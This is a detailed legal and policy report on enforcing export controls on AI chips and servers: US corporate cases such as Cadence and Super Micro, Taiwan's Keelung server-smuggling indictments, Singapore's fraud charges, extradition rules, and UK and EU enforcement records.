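The Justice Department's National Security Division has a policy for companies that report their own crimes. Under the version that applied to Cadence, a company that came forward promptly, cooperated fully and fixed the causes could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement, a written promise not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions. It would pay no criminal fine but would have to give up its gains. Prosecutors could be less generous if there were aggravating factors, such as the involvement of senior managers or exports of especially sensitive items. The company had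 to report to the division itself, not just to BIS.

Cadence received no credit for disclosure. It had about five months to report between closing the CSCC account in September 2020 and receiving a subpoena from BIS in February 2021, and it used part of that time to move the contracts to Phytium. Even an early report might not have prevented prosecution, given the university's military role.

It received only partial credit for cooperation because it had not taken the initiative in obtaining some employees' messages or arranging interviews with some staff in China. That may be hard for any company, since Chinese law restricts handing evidence to foreign prosecutors.

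Prosecutors can also decline a case outright. The division first did so under this policy in May 2024, for MilliporeSigma, a supplier of laboratory chemicals. One of its salespeople had helped a customer send products to China using false papers. In 2025 the division declined to prosecute the Universities Space Research Association, a research contractor whose employee had sold flight software to a Chinese university, and White Deer, an investment firm that had found sanctions violations at a company it had bought. Individuals still pleaded guilty in all three cases.

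In the most recent example, two German subsidiaries of the engineering company Bosch supplied sensors and car software to Huawei without US licences, according to Miller & Chevalier. The products were made in Germany, but the foreign direct product rule covered them because the factories relied on American technology. BIS said that Bosch's small American compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule, which was new in 2020. Bosch reported itself and in June 2026 paid BIS about $36 million. The Justice Department declined to pursue charges, citing the disclosure, the company's cooperation and its prompt reforms.

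These cases show that companies which come forward can avoid prosecution. They don't show how many others found a violation and kept quiet.

### The position of Super Micro and Nvidia

As of December 2026, prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia in the New York server case. Super Micro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. The National Law Review's *Super Micro’s Export Control Issues* (2026) describes the company as blaming rogue individuals who got around its controls.

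That may persuade prosecutors not to charge Super Micro, but it would be a weak defence at trial. Liaw was a director and senior vice president, and the alleged scheme brought the company large sales. Under *Ionia*, which binds the federal courts in New York, Super Micro could be guilty of its employees' crimes despite its policies. Cadence's sales staff also hid the truth from compliance officers, and Cadence still pleaded guilty. But Cadence agreed to the Phytium transfer after its legal team had discovered the problem, whereas the published allegations against Super Micro's associates include nothing comparable about the company's compliance staff.

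Super Micro's history could count against it. It pleaded guilty in 2006 to a felony over computer parts that went to Iran. In 2024 an internal review found weaknesses in its training and record-keeping, but no evidence that employees had knowingly evaded export rules. Two independent directors opened another investigation in April 2026 and set no timetable, according to The Standard's *Super Micro begins independent probe after criminal case against co-founder, others*.

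Super Micro's lawyers are answering a grand jury subpoena, but prosecutors also subpoena witnesses, so charges may not follow. BIS could fine the company even if prosecutors never charge it. The maximum fine would be about $1 billion for the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China in the spring of 2025. Super Micro also faces shareholder suits, in which investors generally have to prove that the company misled them, not that it committed an export crime.

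Nvidia, which is reportedly not a target of the investigation, seems to face less legal risk. The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* cited a Bloomberg report that prosecutors wanted information about the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation. In the server case, Super Micro sold the finished machines, so Nvidia would be criminally liable only if one of its employees had knowingly taken part in the offence or helped with it.

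### Are fines just a cost of business?

Critics of corporate fines argue that large companies can treat them as an expense. Applied Materials' penalty was just under 1 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2022, and the company had expected to lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. Cadence had to pay about 11 per cent of its quarterly revenue of $1.275 billion (EE Times, 2025), or roughly ten days of sales.

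However, the fine should be compared with the profit on the illegal sales. Suppose a company makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales and would be fined two dollars if caught. Breaking the rules is profitable, on average, only if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. How well a fine of twice the transaction value deters companies therefore depends on the share of offenders BIS catches. Some lawmakers want higher fines partly for this reason.

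Shareholders also bear the cost of fines, while the people who made the sales may keep their commissions. Prosecuting those people would be better, but that is often impossible when they live in China.

The Applied Materials and Cadence cases offer little support for the argument, made by defenders of administrative penalties, that such penalties are faster than prosecutions. Applied Materials settled more than three and a half years after its last attempted shipment, and Cadence reached its joint settlement almost four and a half years after its first subpoena.

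A better argument for fines is that they are more certain than convictions. BIS secured the maximum penalty from Applied Materials in a case that prosecutors might well have lost. BIS can also punish companies that ignore warning signs. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* treats the Cadence settlement as an answer to members of Congress who complained in 2024 that BIS was not using its full definition of knowledge. Leniency also encourages disclosure, because a company that expected prosecution either way would have little reason to report itself.

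A conviction can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, because it allows BIS to ban the company from exporting. Applied Materials had about 34,000 employees and earned roughly 90 per cent of its revenue abroad, so a ban would have badly hurt its staff and the chip factories that rely on its machines. The usual example of a conviction's wider harm is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after it was convicted in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later.

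Cadence's experience suggests that the risk to staff and customers is manageable. The company pleaded guilty, stayed in business and did not have to accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors can limit the harm by agreeing the terms with BIS in advance, so this risk is a weak reason not to prosecute a company when the evidence of wilfulness is as strong as it was against Cadence.

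## What can prosecutors charge in the countries chips pass through?

Breaking an American export rule is not automatically a crime in other countries. In Taiwan and Singapore, which AI chips have allegedly passed through on their way to China, prosecutors have instead charged people with fraud, forgery and breach of trust. Those charges can work when someone has lied to a supplier or betrayed an employer, but they probably don't cover a sale in which everyone knew where the chips were going and the paperwork was accurate.

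### The limits of American law abroad

A judge in Taiwan can convict someone only of an offence under Taiwanese law, so an export that breaks American rules may be legal there unless Taiwan has a similar rule.

Many governments base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on which dual-use items to control. Changes to the shared list require consensus among the members, including Russia. The United States adopted its AI chip limits on its own in 2022, so a country that follows only the shared list has no matching control.

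The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reported in October 2026 that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to charge them with some other offence.

### The Taiwanese server case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people in Taiwan's first known case over AI chip smuggling. Some headlines gave the number as eight. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), eight people are charged with breach of trust and forgery over the exports, while the ninth is a defendant only in a related case about money taken from a distributor. Taipei Times (2026) gives the same breakdown from the prosecutors' statement.

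The exporter was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server company on Nvidia's list of approved buyers. Approved buyers had to name the end user and promise not to resell. For orders of eight or more servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger wanted 130 servers with B300 chips, supposedly for a data centre it was renting from Chief Telecom in Taiwan.

The fullest account of the indictment is *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, from the United Daily News site (聯合新聞網). On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's president allegedly signed a statement that the servers would stay in Taiwan and that the company accepted US export law. Two days later, the inspectors visited the data centre. Flying Tiger passed off a price quotation as a lease and hid the fact that the rented area could not support 130 servers. Only some of the visitors were in on the scheme.

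Super Micro approved the sale. The servers came in three batches of 2, 64 and 64 through a distributor called Albatron, which provided the money so that Super Micro would not ask where Flying Tiger's funds came from. When the first buyer could not pay, Albatron's chief executive allegedly found a Chinese buyer. Sixteen servers went directly to China in January 2026, 50 through Indonesia in January and February, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, for a total of 74.

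The other 56 servers were also meant to go to Japan, but customs officers became suspicious and demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. The customs broker allegedly pasted together pages from Super Micro's website to support the application. The coast guard had meanwhile found his false export papers during a drug-smuggling investigation, according to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*. Agents made the first arrests in May, and the 56 servers were never exported.

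| Defendant | Alleged part in the scheme | Sentence that prosecutors want |
|---|---|---|
| Manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office | Hid problems with the site and asked Nvidia to approve the order | 5 years |
| Sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan branch | Coached Flying Tiger on the checks | 5 years |
| Second sales manager at the same branch | Discovered the resale and took a share | 5 years |
| Head of the trading company Long Wins | Found a Chinese customer | 5 years |
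| President of Flying Tiger | Signed the false end-user statement | 3 years |
| Project manager at Chief Telecom | Helped fake the data centre rental | 3 years |
| Head of the customs broker Chance See | Exported the servers and faked permit documents | 18 months |
| Chief executive of Albatron | Provided the money and introduced a buyer | Leniency, because he confessed |

The ninth defendant runs an electronics company that allegedly issued false invoices to take about NT$39 million (well over US$1 million) out of Albatron. He faces a charge of aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, as do Albatron's chief executive and the first Super Micro manager. Reports of an embezzlement charge seem to refer to the breach-of-trust charge.

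Prosecutors allege that the man in charge of Flying Tiger, who has fled, made more than US$21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 each. They described the Nvidia manager as the "core figure", according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. They have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing.

### Whether the Taiwanese charges fit

Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes breach of trust with up to five years in prison. The offence applies to people who manage someone else's affairs, break their duty to that person for unlawful gain or to cause harm, and damage the person's property or interests. The Nvidia and Super Micro managers owed a duty to their employers, and the code lets prosecutors charge outsiders, such as the traders, as accomplices.

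The case is weakest on damage. Super Micro sold 130 expensive servers, and nothing in the published allegations suggests that it wasn't paid. Prosecutors argue that the two companies suffered damaged reputations, lower share prices, extra customs inspections, and penalties for late deliveries to other customers. The defence can reply that the scandal caused these losses, not the sale. The case therefore depends on proving harm to two American companies, although the public interest in it has more to do with where the chips went.

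The forgery charges may also vary in strength. In Taiwan, as in many legal systems, forgery normally means making a document in someone else's name, not just including a lie in one. A separate offence with a lower maximum penalty covers false entries in business records. Flying Tiger's president signed his own company's statement, which seems to fit the lesser offence. The broker's mock-up of Super Micro's web pages is closer to ordinary forgery.

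### Why Taiwan's export law was not the main charge

In Taiwan, exporting strategic high-tech goods without a licence is a crime only if they are going to a "controlled area". *貿易法增訂第十七條之一條文；並修正第十五條、第十七條及第二十七條至第二十八條條文* (2019), published by the Presidential Office (總統府), sets out the Foreign Trade Act's penalties as last amended. Article 27 allows up to five years in prison for the offence. For any other destination, Article 27-2 allows only a fine of up to NT$3 million, a trading ban of up to a year, or the loss of the exporter's registration.

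Taiwan does not treat China as a controlled area for most goods. It used to, but in 2012 the economics ministry proposed taking China off the list except for certain chipmaking machines, including etchers and lithography equipment, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012). In June 2026, 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* reported that the exception still covered only 12 kinds of equipment. The head of the trade agency told legislators that the purpose had been to protect Taiwan's industrial advantage. Legislator Chung Chia-pin added that Taiwanese firms used to send chips to China for assembly, so Taiwan had wanted to keep the machines at home while allowing chip exports to China.

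As a result, someone could face five years in prison for sending China an etching machine without a permit, but only an administrative penalty for sending it a B300 server. The maximum fine is about 0.5 per cent of what Flying Tiger's boss allegedly made. Prosecutors could not use the law on core technology secrets, which carries heavier penalties, because a finished server on general sale is not a trade secret.

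### Taiwan's planned reforms

The government has promised to change this as part of a trade agreement it signed with the United States in 2026. In October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled items, and that sending them to China would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, but he gave no date. The ministry also plans to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made abroad with American technology (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*).

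Some legislators want to go further. Their bill, described in 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*, would allow up to ten years in prison, plus a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, for sending specified chips to China without permission. The same penalty would apply to anyone who routed them through a third country. The third-country clause could matter because 58 of the 74 servers in the Keelung case went through Indonesia or Japan, and a defendant might argue that the export from Taiwan went to a permitted destination.

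At a hearing on 2 November, the law professor Lin Chin-fu argued that the bill was partly unnecessary, because the ministry can already extend the controls by public notice. 呂 reports in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體* that Lin also wanted to cover software and technology and to link fines to the value of the goods. Linking fines to value seems right, because even the bill's maximum fine, roughly US$300,000, is about what Flying Tiger's boss allegedly made on one server.

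On 6 December 2026 the ministry was still studying the wider controls, according to 鉅亨網's *#晶片禁運 新聞* (2026). The ministry also said it was working with the United States on several diversion cases. The reforms will not help the Keelung prosecutors, because a new offence could not apply to exports made before it came into force.

### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore acted before Taiwan or the United States. In February 2025, six months before the first American arrests over AI chips, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Two were Singaporeans accused of conspiring in 2024 to deceive server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The third, a Chinese national, allegedly lied to a supplier in 2023 about the end user. Prosecutors put the value of the transactions at about US$390 million. The law minister said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies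 in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia, and that investigators were checking whether the servers had gone further.

Prosecutors have charged the men with lying to suppliers, not with exporting without a licence. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act makes it an offence to export listed items, or unlisted items connected to weapons of mass destruction, without a licence. The government has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though it objects to companies dishonestly using Singapore to get around them.

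Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, as much as an export-control offence in the United States. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made a false statement dishonestly or with intent to deceive, but they don't have to prove that the supplier lost anything, which is the main difficulty in the Taiwanese case. The outcome of the case against the three men is unconfirmed.

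### The Megaspeed investigation

Singapore has also been investigating Megaspeed, the cloud computing company whose premises Singaporean officers inspected with American officials in 2025. The Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November 2026 that police had been looking since February 2025 at several companies, including Megaspeed and Super Micro, over possible false declarations in server purchases. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported that the ministry complained of Super Micro's "limited cooperation" and had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI to help it get more cooperation.

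Super Micro disputed this. It said that it had been responsive to Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer.

The ministry said it had also investigated Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, over server purchases and possibly inaccurate information given to investigators. It said there was insufficient evidence that she had committed those offences.

Fraud charges can be hard to prove when the supplier is abroad, as the complaint about Super Micro suggests. To prove that a buyer lied to a supplier, police need evidence of what the buyer said, who read it and what the supplier already knew. Much of that evidence may be in California, where Singaporean police cannot search an office or compel anyone to talk. Customs records and the absence of a permit would prove much of an unlicensed export case, and police could obtain that evidence in Singapore.

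### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Breaches of the act can lead to prison.

The rule's legal basis may be narrower than the announcement. The chips were not yet on Malaysia's list of strategic items, and the ministry relied on the act's "catch-all" section, which covers unlisted goods. That section requires exporters to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods will be misused or used for a restricted activity. The act's restricted activities mainly concern weapons of mass destruction, so a defendant who sold chips to a Chinese internet company could argue that the section did not apply. Listing the chips would strengthen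 the ministry's position.

It is unconfirmed whether Malaysian prosecutors have charged anyone under the rule. If the rule works as announced, it has a clear advantage over fraud charges, because exporters without a permit would be guilty even if they had deceived no one.

### When nobody has been deceived

Suppose a company in Singapore bought a server legally, used it for a year and then sold it to a data centre in Shanghai. It never promised to keep the server, and its invoice and customs declaration both named the Shanghai buyer. American prosecutors could charge the company with unlicensed re-export if it knew that the re-export was illegal. Prosecutors in Singapore would have no lie on which to base a fraud charge and no forged document.

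If a seller's management approves a secret sale to China, its employees have not betrayed their employer, so a Taiwanese charge of breach of trust would probably fail. Prosecutors might still have a case if somebody lied to customs. Companies further down the supply chain are also hard to prosecute, since the second or third buyer of a server may never have told the manufacturer anything.

For now, fraud and forgery charges probably cover most large diversions, because manufacturers ask buyers to sign end-user statements, so a smuggler has to lie to get new servers. But manufacturers ask for these statements mainly because American law gives them a reason to. If they stopped asking, or smugglers turned to second-hand servers, prosecutors in countries without their own chip controls would have much less basis for charges.

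### Extradition and the dual criminality rule

American prosecutors can also try to bring a suspect to the United States. Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one country to another for trial or punishment, usually under a treaty. Most treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The offences don't need to have the same name. In *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), the US Supreme Court said it was enough that the particular act was criminal in both countries.

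This gives prosecutors a reason to add fraud to an export charge. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of lying to HSBC about business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions that Canada did not share. In 2020 a judge in British Columbia ruled that the alleged lie would be fraud in Canada, which met the dual criminality test. Meng went home the next year under a deal with American prosecutors, before Canada had decided whether to surrender her.

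A chip smuggler who lied to Super Micro could face the same argument in Singapore. But under another common rule, called specialty, a country can usually try an extradited suspect only for the offences the extradition covered. If a court in Singapore allowed extradition for wire fraud but refused it for the export offence, American prosecutors could pursue only the fraud charge.

The chance of extradition also depends on where the suspect is. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore and Malaysia but not with mainland China or Taiwan, and its arrangement with Hong Kong has been suspended since 2020. Taiwanese law also generally forbids handing over Taiwan's own citizens, so most Taiwanese suspects who stay in Taiwan can realistically be prosecuted only there. The Keelung defendants could still face American charges if they travelled, because a foreign conviction does not prevent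 a US federal prosecution. The signed statement accepting US export law would be useful evidence that Flying Tiger's president acted wilfully.

### Getting evidence from abroad

Mutual legal assistance is the formal process by which one country gathers evidence for another's criminal case. A prosecutor sends a request to the other government, which can ask its own courts to order a bank to produce records or a witness to testify. American judges can make such orders for foreign investigations, so Singapore might be able to get Super Micro's files if the Justice Department supports its request. Police can also share information informally, which is faster, but they cannot force a company to hand anything over that way.

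Taiwan and the United States have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2002, despite having no formal diplomatic relations. Malaysia also has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. Some countries refuse to use search or seizure powers for conduct that would be legal at home, so if they have no matching export offence, foreign prosecutors can be denied evidence as well as suspects.

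Requests for foreign evidence often take months or years. While they wait, federal prosecutors can ask a judge to pause, for up to three years, the time limit for bringing charges. This could keep the limit from running out in some ECRA cases, which prosecutors otherwise have to bring within five years.

### Defendants who stay abroad

If a defendant never comes to the United States, the case usually stalls. Federal courts cannot begin a trial without the defendant, so the charges against Ruei-Tsang Chang in the New York server case remain open while he stays away. An indictment filed in time does not expire, and the US government can meanwhile seize property within its reach or put a foreign company on the Entity List.

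Someone facing US charges can still be arrested when they travel abroad. Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean, was accused of helping to send American radio modules to Iran, some of which were later found in roadside bombs in Iraq. The United States tried and failed to have him extradited from Singapore. Indonesia detained him in 2014 and sent him to the United States in 2016, although the two countries had no extradition treaty. Lim pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 40 months in prison, nearly a decade after the exports.

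## How often do Britain and other European countries prosecute?

Between 2021 and 2025, Britain recorded only two convictions for breaking its ordinary export controls. Both defendants were companies, and neither case involved chips. Britain's tax and customs authority, HMRC, sends hundreds of warning letters a year and lets some exporters pay a compound settlement instead of being prosecuted. No comparable count appears to exist for the EU, where several member states have little or no experience of these cases.

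### The British offences

Most British cases rely on section 68 of the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979. Under section 68(1), exporters commit an offence if they send goods abroad, or bring them to a port for export, without a required licence. This is a strict liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove intent. The fine is three times the value of the goods, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2022). For very cheap goods, the act allows a fine of up to £1,000 instead. Bauer and Bromley (2019), in *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), write that offenders can also face six months in prison, but the act reserves prison for the more serious offence.

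That offence, in section 68(2), applies to anyone "knowingly concerned" in an export or attempted export who intends to evade the restriction. It carries up to ten years in prison and an unlimited fine. It is closer to the American offence, which requires wilfulness. Because it covers attempts, prosecutors can still bring a case if officers stop the goods at the airport.

The strict offence has a shorter deadline for prosecution. Bauer and Bromley give it as six months from the offence, though the customs act lets prosecutors count the six months from when they have enough evidence, up to three years after the offence. Making a false customs declaration and breaking the conditions of a licence are separate offences.

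Sanctions breaches are crimes under different regulations from export licensing offences, though HMRC also investigates many of them. A company that sends a banned machine to Russia can commit a sanctions offence whether or not the machine needed an ordinary export licence. British statistics have often mixed the two kinds of offence.

### HMRC's yearly figures

The table covers ordinary controls on military and dual-use goods, which the government calls strategic export controls. Most of the figures come from the UK government's *UK strategic export controls 2025*. The disclosure figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Export Compliance Daily's *UK Working on 30 Criminal Trade Enforcement Probes*, which reports on a letter from HMRC to Parliament. A dash means that these sources do not give the figure.

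| Year | Seizures | Voluntary disclosures by exporters | Warning letters after disclosures | Compound settlements | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 202 | 212 | – | – | 0 |
| 2022 | 177 | 317 | – | – | 1 |
| 2023 | 266 | 260 | 216 | 9 (£2.3 million) | 0 |
| 2024 | 233 | 310 | 167 | 14 (£5.1 million) | 1 |
| 2025 | 172 | 267 | 212 | 4 (£4.3 million) | 0 |

Both convictions were for the strict offence. VWR International, a laboratory supplier, paid £660 plus costs in 2022 for sending four kilograms of a controlled chemical to Pakistan. EDM Limited paid £80,000 plus about £9,400 in 2024 for sending military training equipment to Qatar. By comparison, BIS counted 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, though the United States has a much larger economy and many of those cases involved guns and general offences.

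The British table also leaves out some people punished for illegal exports under other laws. In 2017 and 2018, Muhammad Choudhary sent night-vision and thermal rifle scopes to support the Taliban. HMRC helped investigate, but he pleaded guilty to terrorism funding offences and received seven years in prison in October 2024, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for terrorism offences after joint HMRC and Met Police investigation*. His case does not appear among that year's export convictions.

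Dividing warning letters by disclosures would give a misleading rate. In 2025 HMRC sent 212 warning letters and 95 letters closing cases without action, and made four settlement offers. That is 311 outcomes for 267 disclosures, so some of the outcomes must relate to earlier years. The table excludes another 66 warning letters that licensing inspectors sent in 2025 after auditing companies with licences.

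A change in counting may also partly explain the apparent fall in settlements and seizures in 2025. In *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade*, the trade minister, Bryant (2026), promised that the 2025 report would separate sanctions cases from ordinary export cases. If the earlier totals included some sanctions cases, the drop from 14 settlements to four overstates the real decline.

### Why the investigation figures disagree

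HMRC pursued 51 criminal investigations in 2024–25, compared with five in 2021–22, according to HMRC's *Company director tried to smuggle thermal imaging rifle sights to Hong Kong* (2026). Each year's figure includes every case open at any point in that year, so a three-year investigation can be counted three times. The 51 may therefore include cases opened in earlier years, and the figure does not show how many suspects were charged.

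The UK government reports a much lower figure of ten criminal investigations into strategic export offences in 2025. Prosecutors approved charges in two cases that year, and four of the ten cases were awaiting trial. HMRC can't bring charges itself. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to charge, based on whether the evidence is strong enough and whether a prosecution would serve the public interest.

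Sanctions cases probably explain most of the increase in HMRC's criminal investigations from ten to 51. HMRC opened no trade sanctions investigations in 2021, but 14 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 29 in 2024, nearly all about Russia. The increase is therefore poor evidence that HMRC has become much more active against ordinary smuggling of technology to China.

Duane Morris' *United Kingdom*, a law firm's summary of HMRC's figures, lists 22 criminal investigations, three charges, 58 seizures, 18 warning letters and one compound settlement in a separate sanctions series for 2025–26. These counts should not be added to the earlier 51, because the years differ and the 51 already seems to include sanctions cases.

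Even the sanctions figures are hard to reconcile. Export Compliance Daily described the 65 investigations that HMRC opened between 2022 and 2024 as criminal. A year later Bryant told Parliament that HMRC had opened 101 sanctions investigations since 2022, of which only 22 were criminal. The 65 most likely included cases that HMRC never treated as criminal. HMRC had referred two of the 22 to prosecutors, and those referrals led to three charges.

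Other agencies bring sanctions cases. In April 2025, the National Crime Agency won the first convictions for breaching Britain's Russia sanctions, according to the UK government's *Cross-government review of sanctions implementation and enforcement*. Those convictions concerned a sanctioned man's finances, not exported goods.

### The rifle sights case

Steven Gates, a company director from Wakefield, tried to send eight thermal-imaging rifle sights to a buyer in Hong Kong without a licence. He described them on the shipping papers as low-value cameras. Officers at Manchester Airport seized three in February 2022 and five more in April 2023. HMRC investigators arrested him the next month, searched his home and found evidence of ten other shipments.

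Prosecutors charged Gates with fraudulently evading an export restriction and knowingly making a false customs declaration. He admitted falsifying the documents. On 6 February 2026, a judge at Leeds Crown Court sentenced him to two years and one month in prison, about a fifth of the maximum for the evasion offence.

The false description made his intent easy to prove, as false descriptions do in many American cases. He also sent more sights after officers seized the first three, which made an innocent mistake hard to believe. The sights were on Britain's military list, and Britain has a partial arms embargo on China that it extended to Hong Kong in 2020. A judge might take a shipment of commercial AI chips less seriously.

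### When HMRC accepts payment

HMRC normally offers a compound settlement only if the exporter reported the breach voluntarily and the breach was inadvertent or due to weak internal controls. It must also believe that it has enough evidence to prosecute, according to HMRC's *Businesses agreeing to a compound settlement for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026). An inadvertent breach can be prosecuted because section 68(1) makes even an honest unlicensed export a crime.

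According to Pinsent Masons, settlement negotiations start at three times the value of the goods, the same as the fine for the strict offence. It says HMRC gives large discounts for disclosure and reform. The exporter can refuse to settle, but HMRC will then refer the case to prosecutors. Paying avoids a conviction, so a company has good reason to accept even if it thinks it might win in court.

HMRC's four settlements in 2025 all concerned military goods. The Export Control Joint Unit, the government's licensing office, reported three of them in its notice *NTE 2025/08* (2025) and the fourth in *NTE 2025/31* (2025). One payment of £3.2 million made up three quarters of the year's total. HMRC has also settled dual-use cases, including one for £374,326 announced in *NTE 2025/05* (2025).

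HMRC's largest settlement for ordinary export offences is the £6.4 million that Airbus Operations paid in 2026. The breaches were mostly failures of record-keeping. Over a sustained period before November 2022, the company had not kept accurate registers of the controlled technology it transferred under general licences. HMRC did not accuse it of sending that technology to a forbidden buyer. A large settlement can therefore be a penalty for poor administration and provide little evidence about diversion.

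### Parliament's criticism and the change on naming

Until June 2026 HMRC did not name companies that accepted compound settlements. In 2022 it refused to tell MPs which company had paid £2.7 million, then the largest settlement. It argued that naming the company would not improve compliance or encourage disclosure, and would be disproportionate. Four House of Commons committees replied that they should at least be told the company, the goods and the destination in private, to judge whether HMRC had handled the case properly. They also asked what officials had done to recover goods that had already arrived.

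HMRC later made a similar argument about sanctions. It said that publicity could disproportionately harm a company that had made an inadvertent mistake and corrected it, and that anonymity gave others a reason to come forward.

MPs renewed the criticism in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Letter to the Minister of State for Trade* (2026). Britain had imposed about £3.7 million in trade sanctions penalties since 2022 without naming any company, while the US Treasury's sanctions office publicised $265.7 million in penalties in 2025 alone. The sub-committee concluded that British companies faced "limited practical consequences" for breaches.

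The comparison is rough, because the American figure also covers financial sanctions and a few large cases can dominate a year. The British figure may also be too high. Bryant replied that HMRC had agreed eight sanctions settlements worth about £2.5 million. The difference between the two British figures is close to the largest settlement, £1.16 million, so the sub-committee may have counted it twice. The lower figure strengthens the sub-committee's criticism.

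The government replied partly by pointing to exports it had prevented. At a hearing in February 2026, an official said that contacting exporters about high-risk sales had stopped 46 shipments and disrupted at least 11 supply routes (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *The UK's trade sanctions regime*, 2026). Stopping a shipment may do more for security than fining the exporter two years later. But the figures are the government's own assessments, and outsiders can't check whether the goods later left by another route.

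HMRC changed its policy that summer, and in June it named Petrofac Facilities Management, which had paid £569,157 for breaching Russia sanctions while closing its business there. It named Airbus in July and Illumina Cambridge, part of a gene-sequencing company, in September. Illumina paid £7.4 million, almost three times the total of the eight earlier sanctions settlements, according to HMRC's *Agreed compound settlements for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026). Illumina Cambridge had been involved in supplies between two foreign companies in its group, and the goods went on to Russia, although none had left from Britain.

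HMRC now makes being named a condition of settlement "where appropriate", according to its *Energy firm named after £500,000 Russia sanctions breach settlement*. However, two exporters of military goods that paid settlements in June 2026 remained anonymous. The government has promised legislation to strengthen HMRC's power to publish names, according to Macfarlanes' *A new era of trade sanctions* (2026).

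It is too early to know whether HMRC was right that naming would discourage disclosure. Voluntary disclosures had already fallen from 310 in 2024 to 267 in 2025, before the change, so a further fall in 2026 would be weak evidence that naming was the cause.

### The EU's law on sanctions crimes

Directive 2024/1226, which the EU adopted in April 2024, requires member states to treat intentional breaches of EU sanctions as crimes. For trade in listed military goods and dual-use items, they must also punish serious negligence. National law largely determines what counts as serious negligence, but it means something worse than ordinary carelessness. The maximum prison sentence for deliberately breaking sanctions on these goods must be at least five years, whatever the goods are worth. For companies, the maximum fine for most kinds of serious breach must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover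 or €40 million.

The careless salesman in the server example committed no crime under US export law. But prosecutors could charge him with serious negligence if he worked in an EU country that had put the directive into law, and the server was a listed dual-use item that ended up in Russia in breach of sanctions.

They could not use the directive if he had broken only an ordinary licensing rule by selling the server to a company in China that was not under EU sanctions. The EU's dual-use regulation would apply, but the Council of the EU's *Comments regarding the SIPRI report* (2020) confirms that it leaves each country to set the crimes and punishments, subject to a general duty to make penalties "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

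National penalties vary widely as a result. Bauer and Bromley report that in 2019 the maximum prison term for an export-control offence was three years in Cyprus, 15 in Germany and 30 in France, while Slovakia had no prison sentence for such offences.

Member states had until 20 May 2025 to adopt the directive, except Denmark, which does not take part. Two months later the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 countries for not reporting that they had fully adopted it. The number that have since finished adopting it is unconfirmed.

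Prosecutions for sanctions crimes were rare before the directive's deadline. Journalists counted only eight prison sentences across Europe for breaking Russia sanctions since 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU technology trade sanctions on Russia*. In the German states that published figures, prosecutors had closed more than two thirds of cases without action. These figures predate the deadline, so they cannot show whether the negligence rule works.

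### Dutch and German cases

Euroturbine, a Dutch supplier of gas turbine parts, depended heavily on sales to Iran. The Dutch government refused it export licences and in February 2009 notified it that exporting the parts required permission because Iran might use them in weapons programmes. The company instead sent parts through shell companies in Bahrain, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

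Prosecutors charged Euroturbine, its director and two employees with unlicensed export, failing to tell the authorities the true destination, money laundering and tax fraud. Police had arrested the three people in 2010, but the trial did not start until 2018. In February 2019 the court fined Euroturbine €500,000 and its Bahraini affiliate €350,000. The director received 12 months in prison, with 11 suspended, and the employees received eight months, with seven suspended. All three also had to do community service. Prosecutors had asked for up to three years in prison.

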